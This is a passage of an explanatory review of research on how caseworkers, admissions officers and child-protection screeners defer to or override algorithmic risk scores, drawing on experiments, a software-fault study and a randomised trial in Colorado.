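Even with complete outcome data, researchers could mistake an override for under-reliance when it serves a goal the score leaves out, such as priority for veterans. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, raise this problem for university admissions, where officers weigh several aims and there is no single correct decision.

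Practitioners also change as they use a tool. They may learn its weak points, stop checking it or grow tired of it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They define four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose that, six months into a trial, caseworkers make the right decision at these rates:

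- 70% if they have never had the tool
- 78% if they are using it for the first time
- 74% if they have used it throughout
- 66% if they used it until now and have just lost it

The immediate effect is 78 − 70 = +8 points, and the habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, is 74 − 78 = −4. Their sum, the global effect, is +4. The skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4, so caseworkers have become worse at deciding without the tool. Reporting only the global effect would hide both the fading benefit and the loss of skill.

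### Research designs for working agencies

One solution is to randomise which cases come with a score. With enough cases, any systematic difference between the two groups' decisions is due to the score. Researchers can also compare how all the households in each group fared, housed or not, without knowing what would have happened to any particular household under a different decision. This measures the effect of providing the tool, which is often what an agency most wants to know, but not how many wrong scores the practitioners followed.

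When a trial randomises case by case, the same caseworker sees scores for some households and not for others, so habits formed on the scored cases can carry over to the rest. If caseworkers defer more to the tool as they use it, the trial will also tend to understate over-reliance, because they see fewer scores than they would after a full launch. Wang and Baiocchi instead propose randomising the practitioners. Some always have the tool, some never do, and others either gain it or lose it at staggered dates. This "stepped double wedge" design lets researchers estimate all four effects, but it leaves fewer practitioners in each group. For a small agency interested only in the global effect, it is more efficient to split practitioners into two groups, one that always has the tool and one that never does.

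Scarcity can also inflate the measured effect of showing scores when both groups compete for the same places. If seeing scores leads caseworkers to house ten more households from the scored group, ten fewer places remain for the other group. The gap between the groups is then 20, although the office has housed no more households in total. Randomising whole offices, each with its own stock of places, would avoid this.

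Researchers can also measure over-reliance when a software fault shows screeners the wrong scores, by recalculating the correct scores later and comparing decisions. Suppose some families are shown as 14 when the model's correct result is 8. Screeners investigate 40% of families correctly shown as 8, 70% of those correctly shown as 14, and 45% of those wrongly shown as 14. The error raised the investigation rate by only 5 percentage points, a sixth of the 30-point difference between the two correctly scored groups, so the screeners must have relied mostly on other information. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a child-protection hotline in which workers were less likely to follow erroneous scores.

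This design lets researchers identify wrong scores without waiting for outcomes. However, "wrong" means only that a score differs from what the model should have produced, and the correct score may itself be a poor prediction. The comparison also fails if the fault mainly affected unusual families, such as those with incomplete records, because screeners might have treated them differently even if the scores had been correct.

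Deliberately showing false scores would be hard to justify ethically. Lee and colleagues found an alternative by building two models of similar accuracy and randomising which one's score admissions officers saw. The officers did not know which model a score came from, and no applicant received a score from a model known to be inferior. The researchers used this to estimate what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

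AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)]

For each applicant on whom the models disagree, H is the higher score and L the lower. Y(H) is 1 if the officers would admit the applicant after seeing the higher score and 0 if they would not, and Y(L) is the same for the lower score. E denotes the average over all these applicants. Officers see only one of the two scores for each applicant, but it is chosen at random, so researchers can estimate the average difference by comparing admission rates between applicants shown with the higher score and those shown with the lower. If officers would admit 40% of applicants when shown the higher score and 30% when shown the lower, the sensitivity is 0.10, or ten percentage points.

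This design needs no outcome data and no agreed definition of a correct decision, so it suits services with several goals. Lee and colleagues used it on 19,545 applications to a selective US university and found little sign that the choice of score affected admissions. But sensitivity to the score doesn't by itself show over-reliance, because a score carries real information and some response to it may be sensible. A sensitivity of zero could mean either that officers weighed the score carefully or that they ignored it. The two models' scores differed by an average of only about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, so the experiment provides little evidence of how officers would react to a wildly wrong score, such as one based on two people's merged files.

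## Why practitioners defer to an estimate

Suppose the caseworker in the invented housing office follows the score of 68 and leaves the family without a place, despite knowing the family will lose its room on Friday. The caseworker may have had too little time for the interview, or seeing the 68 may have lowered their own estimate of the family's need. They may also trust the model after years without an obvious mistake, lack confidence in their own judgement, or fear blame if an override goes wrong. The office's log would look the same in every case, but the remedy would differ. A warning about the model's error rate might reduce misplaced trust, but it wouldn't give the caseworker more time.

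*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes two rival accounts of the bias's main cause. Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that people follow automated output mainly to save effort, whereas a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey attributed the bias to excessive trust. A 1992 simulator study by Mosier's team fits both accounts. When an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% obeyed, compared with 25% who made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The pilots may not have looked at the instruments that contradicted the advice, or they may have looked and believed the checklist instead. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first "weak" automation bias and the second "strong" automation bias.

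### Saving attention

Checking an estimate takes effort, so a person with too much to do may accept it unchecked. If this is the cause, errors should increase as the workload grows and as checking gets harder, and they should mostly disappear when the contrary evidence is easy to see. Skitka's experiments fit the last prediction. The computer's advice swayed students who had to look across at their gauges, but not those who read both sources side by side. Skitka concluded that students in the flying task were more likely to have stopped searching early than to have looked at the gauges and dismissed them.

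*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) summarises two older reviews that support the other predictions. Goddard and colleagues (2012) listed workload, task complexity and time pressure among the conditions that increase reliance on automation. Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even when people had only one task, and linked it to how hard the output was to verify. In the housing office, verifying a score can mean phoning a landlord or waiting for a hospital to reply, and a caseworker with forty open files may well skip these checks. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions.

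Consulting the evidence may not prevent errors, however. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people open the information that would reveal an error and make the error anyway. An office that logs which files its caseworkers open could therefore overestimate how much checking they do. Adding a second person may not help either. Skitka compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone and found no significant difference in either kind of error, although the second member of each pair also had multiplication problems to do.

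### Anchoring on the estimate

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number can pull people's later estimates towards it. If caseworkers anchor on a model's score, their judgments will still end up too close to it after they study the whole file, so giving them more time would solve only part of the problem.

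In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect among 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

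The AI's help reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases but overturned a correct judgement in the other 38, or 7% of all assisted estimates. This 7% is not an over-reliance rate, because the 560 estimates include all those for which the AI was right.

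There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but their average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The researchers did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases. They had more data on how much the experts relied on the AI in general. On average, the final estimates gave the AI's number a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate a weight of 0.55. The countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Even when the AI was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate, it had a weight of 0.30.

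Anchoring may not explain all of this. An expert's careful second estimate from an image and a reasonably good AI estimate should both be close to the true figure, so they would partly agree even if the expert ignored the AI. Some of the 38 reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency, since no group repeated the task without the AI.

The experiment concerns diagnosis, where each image has a correct answer and the expert has little private information, so the 7% is weak evidence of how often caseworkers abandon a sound judgement. In allocation, though, even a modest pull towards an estimate can matter a great deal near a cut-off. If the housing office gives places to households rated 70 or above, a caseworker who would have rated a family at 71 but moves halfway towards a score of 68 ends at 69.5, and the family loses its place. The countdown result also suggests that an office should record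 the size of the errors in its rushed decisions, because the number of errors may not reveal the damage.

### Trust and self-confidence

It is reasonable to trust an aid more after seeing it get many things right, but if users do this, they will be especially bad at catching a very accurate model's rare mistakes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites earlier research that found this pattern, and the mammogram experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* is consistent with it. The experimenters made the system's first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists' accuracy fell sharply on those 12, but every radiologist had seen the initial run of correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much the run contributed.

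In Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher describes a similar effect over time. Systems that gave users direct answers instead of helping them deliberate were associated with growing reliance, and users then became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

Trust cannot be the whole explanation, because Skitka's students underestimated their aid's accuracy and still obeyed most of its wrong instructions. Differences in trust among the students did seem to matter, since those who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), although Skitka at one point describes the opposite relationship.

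Caseworkers rarely find out whether a score was right, so they may come to trust the scores because no one complains. This is much weaker evidence than confirmed successes, since a household that the office wrongly turned away may not come back. Attitudes to AI in general also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI system's data labels. Those with a less favourable view of AI changed more of the labels, including more correct ones, but were still more accurate overall.

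People who doubt their own judgement can also be expected to defer more. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1, using a variant of the weight of advice. Reliance was about 0.18 lower among experts with over 15 years' experience than among those with under five. It was also slightly lower when experts were confident in their unaided estimate, but higher when they felt confident while using the AI. Either feeling confident with the AI made them less careful, or agreeing with it made them feel confident.

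Experience does not always protect people from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones, perhaps because they had also had longer to get used to relying on the automation. Confidence does not make a practitioner right either, since a confident caseworker with poor judgement will reject good scores as readily as bad ones.

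### When following is the safer choice

Unlike the other causes, fear of blame can lead a caseworker to follow a score that they believe is wrong. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a legal report, suggests that people may follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility. An override is the caseworker's own decision, but if they follow a score that turns out to be wrong, they can share the blame with the developers and the managers who bought the model.

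Suppose a caseworker can expect 10 units of blame (complaints, reviews and career damage) for overriding a correct score, and 2 for following a wrong one. After interviewing a family, the caseworker thinks there is a 70% chance that the family's score is wrong.

| | Blame if the score is wrong (70%) | Blame if the score is right (30%) | Expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the score | 2 | 0 | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 |
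| Override it | 0 | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |

Following the score is more than twice as likely to be a mistake as overriding it, but it carries less than half the expected blame. Let *p* be the chance that the score is wrong, and let the blame be 2 for wrongly following it and 10 for wrongly overriding it. A caseworker who cares only about blame will override when *p* is above about 83%, where 2*p* exceeds 10(1 − *p*). If both mistakes do equal harm, the agency would want an override whenever *p* is above 50%. Between 50% and 83%, the caseworker avoids blame by following the score, even though overriding it would do less expected harm to the people the office serves.

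Most caseworkers also care about the families. Suppose the caseworker counts the harm from either mistake as 10 units, on top of the blame. The threshold then falls to 62.5%, so the caseworker would override at 70% but still defer at 60%. The numbers are invented, but the threshold will stay above 50% whenever a wrong override is worse for the caseworker than an equally harmful decision to follow. This also limits what disclosure can do. If learning about the model's weaknesses raises *p* from 60% to 75% for a caseworker who considers only blame, that caseworker will have a better estimate but will still follow the score.

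There is little direct evidence that practitioners defer to an estimate to shift responsibility, though Albright's explanation of the Kentucky bail decisions fits this motive. In Skitka's flying task, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But those students had no career at stake, and some may have blamed the aid only after noticing their mistakes.

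If unequal blame causes deference, holding people equally responsible for both kinds of mistake should reduce it. In the example, this would return the threshold to 50%. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later test in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated battle. Those whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80%, but accountability eliminated the difference.

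The results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier and colleagues found that making airline-type pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect on their performance. Performance seemed to depend instead on whether pilots already felt accountable, and an agency can't easily create that feeling with a new form. Feeling accountable may not even cause pilots to check their instruments, since conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both.

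Scrutiny can even make people rely on an algorithm too little. In an experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's advice was 85% accurate. Making them concerned about how others would see them reduced the share of advice they followed by 4.5 percentage points and their accuracy from 80.9% to 78.2%. When they rejected the advice, their own answers were right only about a quarter of the time. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people under scrutiny anticipate what their judges will value. A caseworker may therefore override the algorithm too often if their manager admires independent judgement, but hardly ever if their manager asks about every override.

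### Three Dutch experiments

People might also defer to an algorithm simply because it is an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this by asking participants to act as members of a Dutch school board that had to let one of three teachers go. For each teacher, participants saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and others that human consultants had produced the same scores. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

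The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide whether to believe the scores or the evaluations. The table shows how many dismissed that teacher.

| Experiment | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
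| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The first two experiments found no significant difference, separately or combined, between the share of participants who followed the algorithm and the share who followed the consultants. The combined results make it unlikely that calling the source an algorithm raised the share who followed it by more than about four percentage points. Lay participants were a sensible choice because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. Among the civil servants, significantly fewer followed the algorithm than followed the consultants.

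These results are strong evidence against automatic respect for algorithms, at least in this setting, but much weaker evidence about the other causes of deference. The written evaluation appeared in the same table as the score, so participants, much like the students in Skitka's scenarios, had no other evidence to look for. They also had no history with the scoring system, and their jobs were not at stake. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials may become more deferential as they gain experience with systems that perform well.

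The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for half of the participants and, for the other half, the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent. In the second experiment, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher when the surname was Moroccan and 8.6% when it was Dutch. The effect was no stronger for algorithmic advice than for human advice.

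This is fairly weak evidence of selective adherence. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers justified by saying they had predicted its direction, and it was no longer significant when they excluded people who had misread the task. The Moroccan surname also appeared only on the teacher with the lowest score, so the result would have been the same if participants were more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite some support from real decisions, in a study of Kentucky court records where judges were more likely to accept low risk scores for white defendants and to override similar scores for Black defendants.

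The surname effect was in the opposite direction among the civil servants, who dismissed the low-scoring teacher 5.0% of the time when the surname was Moroccan and 8.3% when it was Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both this reversal and the civil servants' distrust of the algorithm mainly to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, weeks before the survey. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the algorithm's advice was not significantly less popular than the consultants'.

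The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to the faults of algorithms, perhaps only for a while. They also note that the invitation came from a panel with links to the government, so the civil servants may have given the answers they thought looked best, despite a promise of anonymity. In a real office, fear of blame could also lead officials to override a score. It normally favours deference, but after a scandal like this one, following a discriminatory score may be more dangerous to an official's career than overriding it.

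## Evidence from child protection

Researchers have studied American child protection more than any other allocation setting. The research covers practitioners making real decisions, whereas participants in the Dutch experiments made decisions about invented teachers. The evidence includes data from a software fault, a randomised trial and recordings of staff at work.

The scarce service here is an investigation. Teachers, doctors, police officers and relatives report suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline. Staff either "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Wrongly screening out a report can leave a child in danger, while an unnecessary investigation is intrusive and takes investigators' time that another family may have needed.

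### Allegheny's scores and its threshold of 18

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County launched in August 2016. The tool predicted whether each child in a report would be placed outside the home and whether someone would report the child again. The hotline worker saw one score from 1 to 20, the highest that any child in the report received on either prediction.

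If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. For reports without the label, the score was only information. A report could show a 20 and not get the label, for example if the 20 was for the predicted risk of another report and the highest placement score was 15.

### When the scores were wrong

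For more than two years, a software fault gave Allegheny's workers the wrong score for some reports. Database queries that should have returned details of a family's past sometimes returned zeros, so a parent with a record could appear to have none. The workers did not know about the fault, but they could still open the correct records in a separate system. The county later recalculated the scores, which allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to compare the scores workers saw with the correct ones. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close, and those that were wrong were usually too low.

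Workers used more than the displayed score to decide which reports to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others.

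Workers compensated less well for scores that were too high. Across most of the scale, they screened in these reports about as often as correctly scored ones, though they were more sceptical at the top. They screened in 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Like other agreement rates, these figures do not measure the label's influence, because workers screened in about 45% of reports overall and would probably have investigated many of the mislabelled families anyway.

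The workers had not ignored the tool either. The overall share of reports they screened in barely changed after the launch, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as it could. But among reports whose correct placement score was 18 or more, the share rose from 58% to 71%. Oddly, workers screened in these reports at about the same rate whatever placement score the fault caused the tool to show, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

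A longer version of the study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), suggests two explanations. Most of these reports still showed fairly high scores, since only a tenth of the scores were wrong by more than five points. The tool may also have made workers pay more attention to families' histories in general. If so, it changed how they assessed reports as well as giving them a score to follow.

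The longer version also warns that the fault did not affect families at random. A query that wrongly returns zero can only distort the score of a family that has something on record. These families tend to be at higher risk, so workers would have investigated them more often even without looking at the score. The comparison is therefore good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but it can't show how much a wrong score pushed them towards the wrong decision.

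To deal with part of this problem, Fogliato and colleagues compared reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the score shown was too low, the odds that a worker screened in the report were about 1.7 times as high as when the score shown was correct. Once investigated, these families had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened. Workers had apparently noticed signs of danger that even the correct score did not capture.

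The longer version's only hint of automation bias comes from the mistaken labels. A wrongly labelled report had about 2.4 times the odds of being screened in compared with a similar, correctly scored report, but only about 0.3 times the odds of leading to services. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Only 41 reports were wrongly labelled, so a share like the 57% above has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Still, it is plausible that workers would defer most where an override meant asking a supervisor. They would then be deferring to a procedure, which they could do without believing the score.

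De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers coped well with the fault because they could check the original records and many had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also gave no explanation of its scores. Showing the inputs might have helped workers notice the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded them that they had seen the family's history and need not open the file. The researchers could not test which would have happened.

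### New and experienced workers

If learning the job without a score protects workers from over-reliance, the protection should fade as new staff replace them. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) looked for differences between 11 senior screeners, who had worked at the hotline before the score was launched, 16 junior screeners, who started afterward, and 49 temporary screeners. They used 28,736 Allegheny reports from December 2016 to December 2019.

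After adjusting for the details of the report, each extra point on the score raised the chance that a screener would screen the report in by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior screeners. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior staff and 21 for junior staff. The junior screeners therefore followed the score slightly more closely, but they did not substitute it for reading the report. They also screened in fewer reports than senior staff at every score.

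Experience made no clear difference to how well screeners compensated for the fault. Among reports without the mandatory label, all three experience groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to screen in a report whose displayed score was too low than a report for which the same score was correct. This is reassuring for agencies with high staff turnover, but all the screeners could open the same correct records, and a county that removed this access to save time might get a different result.

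None of the groups reliably corrected scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may care more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation, and that overestimates may be harder to spot. The second explanation fits the fault. If a score is too low because a record is missing from its inputs, a worker who opens the file will find that record, but the file may contain nothing to draw attention to a score that is too high.

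The county fixed the fault in February 2019. Among reports about Black or white children, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of investigation while the fault lasted, and 1.9 percentage points afterwards. The corrected scores agreed better with the records that workers were reading, so the association would have strengthened even if nobody's trust in the tool had changed. The increase therefore does not by itself show growing deference, though an agency could easily read it that way. The study did not measure whether the children were safer, so it does not show whether junior or senior staff made better decisions.

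### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether giving workers a score protects children. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large, unnamed Colorado county. On weekday mornings, teams of about six workers discussed newly reported families and screened in about 30% of them. The score, again from 1 to 20, reflected a child's predicted chance of removal within two years. A 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a 15 meant 14% and a 20 meant 48%.

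The model relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The team heard the allegation first, and then one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. For households randomly assigned to the control group, the screen showed no score and the discussion carried on as usual. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again, so the trial could measure the effects of showing the team a score over many months.

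The sample contained 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the discussions where one was available, and may have looked at it in others without noting it. To measure harm, Grimon and Mills linked the 3,431 children reported in the first year to statewide hospital records. The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

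| Hospital outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits for injuries, per child | 0.21 | −0.06 | −0.11 to −0.01 |
| High-priority visits, per child | 0.66 | −0.10 | −0.21 to +0.01 |
| Avoidable emergency visits, per child | 0.168 | −0.020 | −0.063 to +0.023 |
| Visits for intentional injuries, per child | 0.020 | −0.007 | −0.016 to +0.002 |
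| Visits coded as maltreatment, per child | 0.013 | −0.001 | −0.010 to +0.007 |
| Children among the worst-affected 1% | 1.6% | −1.1 points | −1.8 to −0.4 points |

Visits for injuries fell by 29%, although the interval runs from about 6% to about 51%. Visits that doctors coded as maltreatment were too rare to show a clear change. The researchers found no effect of the score on hospital visits for cancer or COVID-19, which suggests that families had not begun to avoid hospitals. They chose the first-year sample after registering their plan, but the main results held when they included everyone. The trial belonged to a research programme co-led by the tool's developer, Rhema Vaithianathan. Even so, random assignment and independent hospital records make this the strongest evidence that a score can improve real allocation decisions.

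Surprisingly, the score helped even though the overall investigation rate did not change and teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. A manager who measured only how closely decisions followed the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

The teams seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children whom teams screened in with the score, compared with 6% of those screened in without it. The investigators themselves did not normally see the score. Children whom teams screened out with the score later had less serious hospital records than those screened out without it, though this difference was only weakly significant.

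Grimon and Mills also analysed the teams' notes. With a score available, teams paid more attention to which adult had custody, to every child in the report and to what was new in the allegation. The researchers suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which freed workers to concentrate on information the model lacked. If so, a score can make that information more useful instead of displacing it. The evidence for this explanation is less direct than for the fall in injuries, because the trial did not randomise what the teams discussed.

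The score may also have corrected a bias in the workers' judgement. When teams did not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. This gap largely disappeared when teams saw the score. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The workers in this trial knew what the model included and excluded, and had contributed to its design. Their training also used examples to discourage them from deciding on the score alone. These are plausible reasons why they used the score well, but the trial cannot test them, because the same workers handled both groups of households. The trial shows the effect of giving a score to people who understand its limits. Testing whether that understanding matters would require randomising what people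 know about the model.

The trial also does not provide an over-reliance rate. Grimon and Mills estimated that teams with the score probably did at least as well as an automatic rule would have, though the estimate was imprecise. They found that teams could identify high-scoring children who would come to little harm. Requiring an investigation above some threshold score would therefore probably not have helped in this county, which fits the doubts about Allegheny's mandatory label.

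### Effects elsewhere

Studies of other counties find smaller or less consistent effects. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a western county where a software quirk let teams see scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. It compares how decisions changed in the two sessions, using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some others to a less intrusive type of investigation. It had no detectable effect on higher-risk reports. The effects also faded over time, whereas the score's influence should have grown if workers had been developing automation bias.

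Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, examined more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After counties adopted predictive tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among poor and high-risk children. Subsequent confirmed maltreatment did not fall. Investigators used many of these tools after a report had been accepted for investigation, so the study does not directly test tools for choosing whom to investigate.

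The main argument that deference is widespread comes from an analysis of national data from 2010 to 2023, *Routinized Deference*. After counties adopted screening tools, the number of investigations did not rise and the share that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 15%. *Routinized Deference* attributes this to a loss of analytical skill among workers who, under time pressure, default to the tool's recommendation. That is possible, but the share of confirmed cases is only an indirect measure of deference, because it depends on what investigators find and how they classify it, not just on whether anybody followed a score. In Allegheny, the share of investigated families for whom the county opened a case rose from 18% to 21% after the tool was launched.

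### What workers in Douglas County said

Decision records show whether workers departed from a score, but seldom why. Douglas County, Colorado, allowed researchers to film the meetings in which its teams screened reports. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. The county randomly selected some teams to have access to its new tool, which used 460 variables from child-protection and public-benefits records to score, from 1 to 20, a child's risk of being removed from home within two years.

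All the workers had three hours of training. They learned that the score came from historical records, did not reflect the current report and did not oblige them to do anything. Teams reviewed the family's history and the new allegation, reached an initial view, and only then looked at the score. They spent about 12 minutes on each report on average.

When the score matched the team's view, the workers acknowledged it and moved on, and they never criticised it. They tended to dismiss scores in the middle of the range as useless, because they had to choose between two options and a middling score did not seem to support either. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me".

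This reaction makes sense if the risks in the middle of the scale differ little, as Eiermann and colleagues suggest. But it also shows the danger of treating a rank as a verdict. One team that could not decide about a complicated report felt that its score of 8 did not settle the question either. In Douglas County, every score below 9 meant less than a 5% chance of removal, compared with 35% for a 20. The screen displayed these percentages, yet the workers discussed only the 1 to 20 score. Teams in the Colorado trial did the same.

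When the team disagreed with the score, the workers usually explained the disagreement by pointing to the model's limits. They said it gave too much weight to the past or to particular risk factors, such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. In one case, a parent's recent divorce seemed to have led to drinking and drug use, which a worker argued the score could not "catch". In another, the team thought the score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent with whom the child did not stay overnight.

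The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. After seeing a score of 16, one team reconsidered a report of physical abuse that it had planned to screen out. After seeing a score of 20, another team asked colleagues who were already dealing with the child to look into a new allegation of sexual abuse. Scores and decisions were not significantly associated across the transcripts. The recordings were part of a larger randomised trial of the tool. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams in the trial with access to scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. A few changed decisions among hundreds are consistent with such a small effect.

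The recordings date from soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew that researchers would watch them. The workers may have wanted to look independent, although they did not know what the researchers were studying. They also formed a view during the discussion, before they saw the number, which could have protected them from anchoring. They may have found that view harder to abandon because they had stated it to colleagues.

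### Interviews with practitioners

Snow (2021) interviewed 13 children's services practitioners at four sites in the United States and Britain for *From satisficing to artificing*. Nine described combining the tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored it, and one deferred to it; some fitted more than one description. The one who deferred would have investigated a child whom the tool flagged as high-risk, even though their own previous contact with the child had raised no concerns. Snow thinks the reason may have been caution about the child's safety rather than trust in the tool.

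The interviews are weak evidence of how common each response is. The sample was tiny, and practitioners at two of the four sites were not yet using the tool, so they were predicting their own behaviour. People may also be reluctant to admit that they do what a computer tells them. The practitioner who deferred to the tool revealed this only in response to a concrete example. When Snow asked about the tool in general, the same person denied that any number of flags would guide the decision.

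Practitioners who ignored the tools tended to understand them poorly. Some had no idea what data the tools used. Others rejected them for considering only numbers, although both machine-learning tools in the study also used case notes. One objected that a tool might not be "100% accurate every time", a standard that no human colleague could meet. Practitioners who combined the tool with their own judgement could name many of its inputs and knew its weaknesses, which they treated as a reason to make further enquiries.

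*Decision-Making in the Age of the Algorithm*, a set of slides based on this research, concludes that helping practitioners understand a tool makes them more likely to use its advice. The interviews can't establish this, because people who like a tool may take more trouble to learn about it. Some practitioners with the same training on the same tool ended up with very different levels of understanding. If the conclusion is right, explaining a model's limits could reduce algorithm aversion as well as automation bias.

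### Sound judgement or a convenient excuse

Workers have good reasons to depart from these scores. The Colorado models did not use the allegation that the team had to assess. Colorado law requires the county to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and scores 1. It also prevents the county from investigating a family with a long history when the new allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect. In both situations, following the score would be wrong even if the model predicted the risk of removal accurately.

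However, some of the explanations in the Douglas County transcripts look like rationalisations. One worker attributed a low score to a family history that contained only a drink-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. Other workers guessed that alcohol had inflated a score without knowing how much weight the model gave it. Several admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not understand what the scores meant. The worker who mentioned the drink-driving charge was still right that the model could not take the family's recent troubles into account, so workers can misunderstand a model and still make a reasonable decision.

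The one-sided use of the criticisms is more worrying. If a model doesn't use the current report, that limit affects the scores the team agrees with as well as those it disputes. A worker who mentions the limit only after an unwelcome score is using it to defend a decision. It becomes a good reason for an override when the worker can identify a specific fact that the model lacks and explain which way it should move the estimate. The allegations against a parent whom the child no longer stays with meet this test, because they suggest that the score is too high. The objection "It's only based on history" fails the test because it applies equally to every family.

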